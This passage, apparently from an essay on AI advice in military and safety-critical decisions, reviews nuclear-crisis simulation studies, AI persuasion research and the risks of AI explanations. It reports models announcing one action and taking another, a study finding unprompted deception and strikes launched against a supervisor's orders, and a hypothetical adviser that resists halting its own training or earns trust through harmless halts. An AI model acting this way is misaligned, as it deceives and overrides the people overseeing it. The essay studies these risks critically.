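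Deadlines may also affect how AI models behave. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. In games without a deadline, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was so cautious that it lost every match against the other models. In games with a deadline, it won 75 percent of its matches against them and used tactical nuclear weapons in every game.

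GPT-5.2's deadline was a number of turns described in the text, and the model could presumably have taken as long over each move as before. If the deadline's effect carries over to real advice, an officer who tells an AI system that he has only four minutes may change its recommendation as well as its speed.

Even the language of a prompt can change a model's advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise the only nuclear power in a fictional contest on its last move. The instructions stressed winning, ruled out retaliation and did not mention civilians. In one version, the country was already certain to win, so a nuclear strike was unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended one in 40 percent of the English trials, but in none of the Japanese trials.

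| What changed | What the researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| State advised, from the United States to North Korea (Jensen and colleagues) | Answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use, average of eight models | 10% | 31% |
| Scenario with a deadline instead of an open-ended one (Payne) | Games in which GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |
| Question in Japanese instead of English (Touchent) | Unnecessary nuclear strikes recommended by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 0% |
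| Added instruction to write out all reasoning in English (Touchent) | The same | 40% | 93% |

These percentages are poor predictions of what a military system would recommend. Payne's models were playing to win, not advising a person, and his deadlines came with different stories, so he could not fully separate their effects. *The Prompt War* (2025) similarly argues that the complicated patterns of escalation in long simulated wars make it hard to find a simple cause. Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers or human answers for comparison. Touchent's board game left out most of the reasons not to use nuclear weapons, and five of the nine models recommended a strike in nearly every version.

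Models released since these tests may do better, but we can't assume so just because they reason better. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models in simulated settings, in which better reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices.

The instability matters because the weight of a recommendation depends on how often the system gives it wrongly. Suppose a model recommends firing in 90 percent of real attacks, but also in 1 percent of harmless cases with one wording and 3 percent with another. If the odds of an attack were 1 to 50 beforehand, the probability of a real attack after a recommendation to fire would be 64 percent with the first wording and 38 percent with the second. The threefold difference in this hypothetical example is about as large as the one Jensen and colleagues found between states. An officer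 who saw only the recommendation could not tell which probability applied.

### Advice that argues back

Unlike Patriot's symbol, a language model can give operators as many reasons as they ask for, and it is very good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people in nearly 19,000 online conversations, most of which involved trying to win someone over to a position on a British political issue. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

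The debaters increased agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems increased it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who were initially opposed, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI system ended up in favour, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the groups of human persuaders. In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional fundraisers did.

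Much of the AI systems' advantage came from writing faster and at greater length. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human speed and length, an AI system did only as well as debaters who had received extra coaching. A military could therefore limit how much its advisory systems write, which would remove their lead over the best human persuaders. But a system that argues as well as a champion debater could still talk an officer into a mistake.

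Conditions in the experiments were very different from those in a control room. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, the researchers had told the AI systems to persuade, and no lives depended on the participants' opinions. A Patriot crew with one minute to decide would barely have time to read a 294-word reply. Persuasion is a greater danger when officers choose targets hours in advance, or when a leader has ten minutes to discuss a warning.

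A language model can also give a wrong answer in the same calm, detailed prose as a right one, so its tone gives less warning of a mistake than the coordinator's yelling did aboard *Vincennes*.

### Why an explanation is not independent evidence

An officer who doubts a recommendation will ask for the reasons. These are useful if they lead to evidence the officer can check, such as a photograph and its date. The explanation adds little by itself, because the same model generated it from the same data as the recommendation, and any error in that data is likely to affect both.

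An AI system's explanation of its own recommendation raises the same problem as several reports from one source. If a model can write a plausible case for a wrong recommendation almost as often as for a right one, reading that case should barely change the estimated chance that the recommendation is right. An explanation can more easily count against a recommendation, because a false reason reveals a problem, while one with no obvious faults may only be well written. If an AI system had recommended the Minab site because a military database listed it, an explanation citing that database would have been accurate and sounded well sourced.

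A model's stated reasons may also have little effect on what it does. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of further escalation, and in the same turn threatened a strategic nuclear strike. GPT-5.2 called one of its nuclear attacks "strictly limited to military targets", although the option it had chosen was an expanded nuclear campaign. (The simulation, which included random accidents, then turned that attack into all-out nuclear war.)

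Asking an AI system for its reasons can change its recommendation. In Touchent's test, telling Claude to write out all its analysis in English more than doubled the rate at which it recommended an unnecessary strike. An officer who asked for a fuller explanation might therefore get reasons for a different recommendation from the one Claude would otherwise have made. In the ordinary English trials, Claude recommended a strike in one of the 13 answers that used moral language and in 11 of the 17 that did not. The reasoning may have guided the choice, but Touchent does not claim that it did, because the model produces both together.

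Research cited by Kahn and colleagues suggests that the best designs make people check advice themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

### Many copies of one adviser

When a thousand officers consult copies of the same language model, their advice comes from a single source. The answers will still sometimes differ, because the model's output is partly random. This variation is useful because an officer who asks the same question five times and gets recommendations for both nuclear and non-nuclear action learns not to rely on any of them.

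Agreement among copies of the same model is limited evidence that their advice is sound, because a flaw in the model or its data can bias every copy in the same direction. Google's Gemini gave the most consistent answers to the crisis questions set by Jensen and colleagues, but it recommended nuclear use most often. Agreement among models from different companies is better evidence, though their developers may have trained them on much of the same text, and in a military system they may all use the same database. In Touchent's game, the five models that nearly always recommended a strike came from five different companies.

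Maven is also replacing older systems. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September 2026 that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" of them (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). A single system is easier to use and saves people from copying data between screens. But American officers recognized the June 1980 alarm as false partly because their command posts showed different numbers. If the older systems processed their data separately, replacing them removes some chances to notice such discrepancies.

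The military can also change the model inside a system that looks the same to its users. After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, the Pentagon said it was considering models from Google, OpenAI and xAI as replacements in Maven. Jensen and colleagues compared models on crisis questions and found significant differences between the two models in 27 of 28 pairs. Good test results for one model would therefore be little evidence of how its successor would perform, and officers who had learned the old model's weaknesses would have to learn the new one's.

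### When the decision is about AI

Suppose engineers are training a new AI model and see signs that it has broken into computers outside its test environment. They have to decide quickly whether to halt training. The records may be too long to read in time, so they ask another AI system to summarise them and recommend what to do.

Unlike a radar, which has no stake in whether its operators fire, an AI adviser might have a stake in this decision, because it could be a copy of the model under investigation or an earlier version that the company plans to develop further. Even without wanting anything in the human sense, it might lean towards continuing if its training happened to reward answers that kept projects going.

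There is little direct evidence about how an AI system would advise on halting a training run. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that systems with the wrong objectives could use persuasion to influence the people auditing them, but their experiments did not test this. The models in Payne's study often announced one action and took a more aggressive one. This shows that they could deceive an opponent in a game that allowed it, but deceiving their own developers would be quite different. Although it was only a simulation, the 2025 study of 12 models is more worrying because it reportedly found deception that nobody had asked for and nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders.

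A shared fault seems at least as likely as a conflict of interest. If a training mistake led the new model to treat a break-in as an acceptable way to finish a task, an adviser trained in the same way might read the records and flag no problem. Its answer would be mistaken rather than deceptive, like the second Patriot battery's report of the same false missile that the first had reported.

Engineers who knew which way an AI system's advice was biased could allow for it. If the system favoured continuing, its advice to continue would be weak evidence, and its advice to halt would be stronger. But engineers would rarely be certain of the bias, and a system trying to mislead them might recommend a few harmless halts to earn their trust.

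Keeping AI out of the decision altogether would also be risky, because people working alone could miss the one important entry in millions of lines of records. It would be safer to have the AI adviser point to specific entries that engineers can read themselves. A second model with a different training history could search the same records, provided the model under investigation could not have altered them.

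The engineers' choice is also easier than a captain's, because they can usually save a training run, pause it and resume it later, whereas a missile can't be recalled. A pause is more like starting the bombers' engines in June 1980 than launching an attack, so weaker evidence can justify it. Idle computers and a late product can cost a company a great deal, which gives people a stake in the answer too, and a pause will not undo harm the model has already done elsewhere. But engineers who can afford a pause do not need to settle the argument with their adviser first.

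### Whether the historical cases transfer

Many people who study these incidents conclude that human operators need the time and authority to refuse a machine's advice. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* uses the Tornado shootdown to apply this argument to AI. It favours the researcher Larry Lewis's idea of "tactical patience", in which an uncrewed system could move closer to a possible threat to identify it properly, at the risk of being destroyed. Waiting makes sense when a missed threat would endanger only a machine. It would have been harder to ask this of the Patriot crew, who believed that a missile was coming towards them.

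The Army has given Patriot operators more control over some shots. Brookings cites a manual that allows them to engage aircraft and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which a person decides whether and when to fire. They can use either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically choose automatic. This division is reasonable, but it depends on the system classifying targets correctly. It might not have protected the Tornado, which the software had labelled as an anti-radiation missile.

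Supporters of automation reply that refusing a system's advice can also get people killed, and the attack on *Stark* showed that they are right. A Patriot crew that rejected every missile label in 2003 would have spared two friendly aircraft but let through nine ballistic missiles aimed at places that Patriot was defending. People who argue for a right to refuse sometimes write as if most alarms were false, like Petrov's.

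They also point out that the radar was right in 1988, but it supplied measurements rather than advice. A language model that summarised the radar picture for a captain would have had a role closer to the coordinator's, and a captain who relied on the summary could repeat Lustig's mistake of not looking at the altitude himself. The case is a good argument for trusting instruments and putting their readings where officers can see them, but a weak one for trusting advice.

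The broader claim that machines are often more accurate is plausible for narrow tasks such as spotting vehicles in photographs, where people get tired. There is little public evidence for it in AI targeting as a whole. The finding that twenty people with Maven could match 2,000 without it is about efficiency, and the Pentagon and Palantir would not comment on the system's performance in Iran. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation published by Airwars and The Intercept, examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia. It found that civilian harm had increased and that there was no evidence that AI had reduced it. The increase does not prove that AI was to blame, since the number and type of strikes could also have changed, but it gives little support to the claim of greater accuracy.

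The strike on the school in Minab may be a better argument for AI. If the preliminary findings are right, people relied on an old database even though the school's sports fields were visible from above. Software that compared new images with old target lists might have flagged the site for another look. If such software raised a false warning, an analyst would lose some time, but a mistaken recommendation to strike could kill people.

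The lesson about independent evidence applies best to AI advice, because it does not depend on how a machine works. It may be harder to apply to language models, which can repeat a wrong answer in different words and so appear to confirm it. Base-rate calculations also apply, but only if someone has measured the error rates of the whole system, with the model, data and wording that officers will use.

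The authority to refuse a system's advice is worth keeping, but the historical cases suggest that it is not enough. The crew that shot down the Tornado had that authority but too little time and evidence to use it well. An officer approving hundreds of AI-generated targets might be in the same position, even with no missile on the way, if his commanders set too fast a pace. That time pressure is easier to relieve than the pressure of an incoming missile, because commanders can slow the pace.

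Petrov's reliance on instinct is a poor example for officers using AI. Few of them will know a language model as well as he knew Oko, and their sense of when it is wrong may depend mostly on its writing style. Unlike Petrov, they can rephrase the question and see whether the answer changes.
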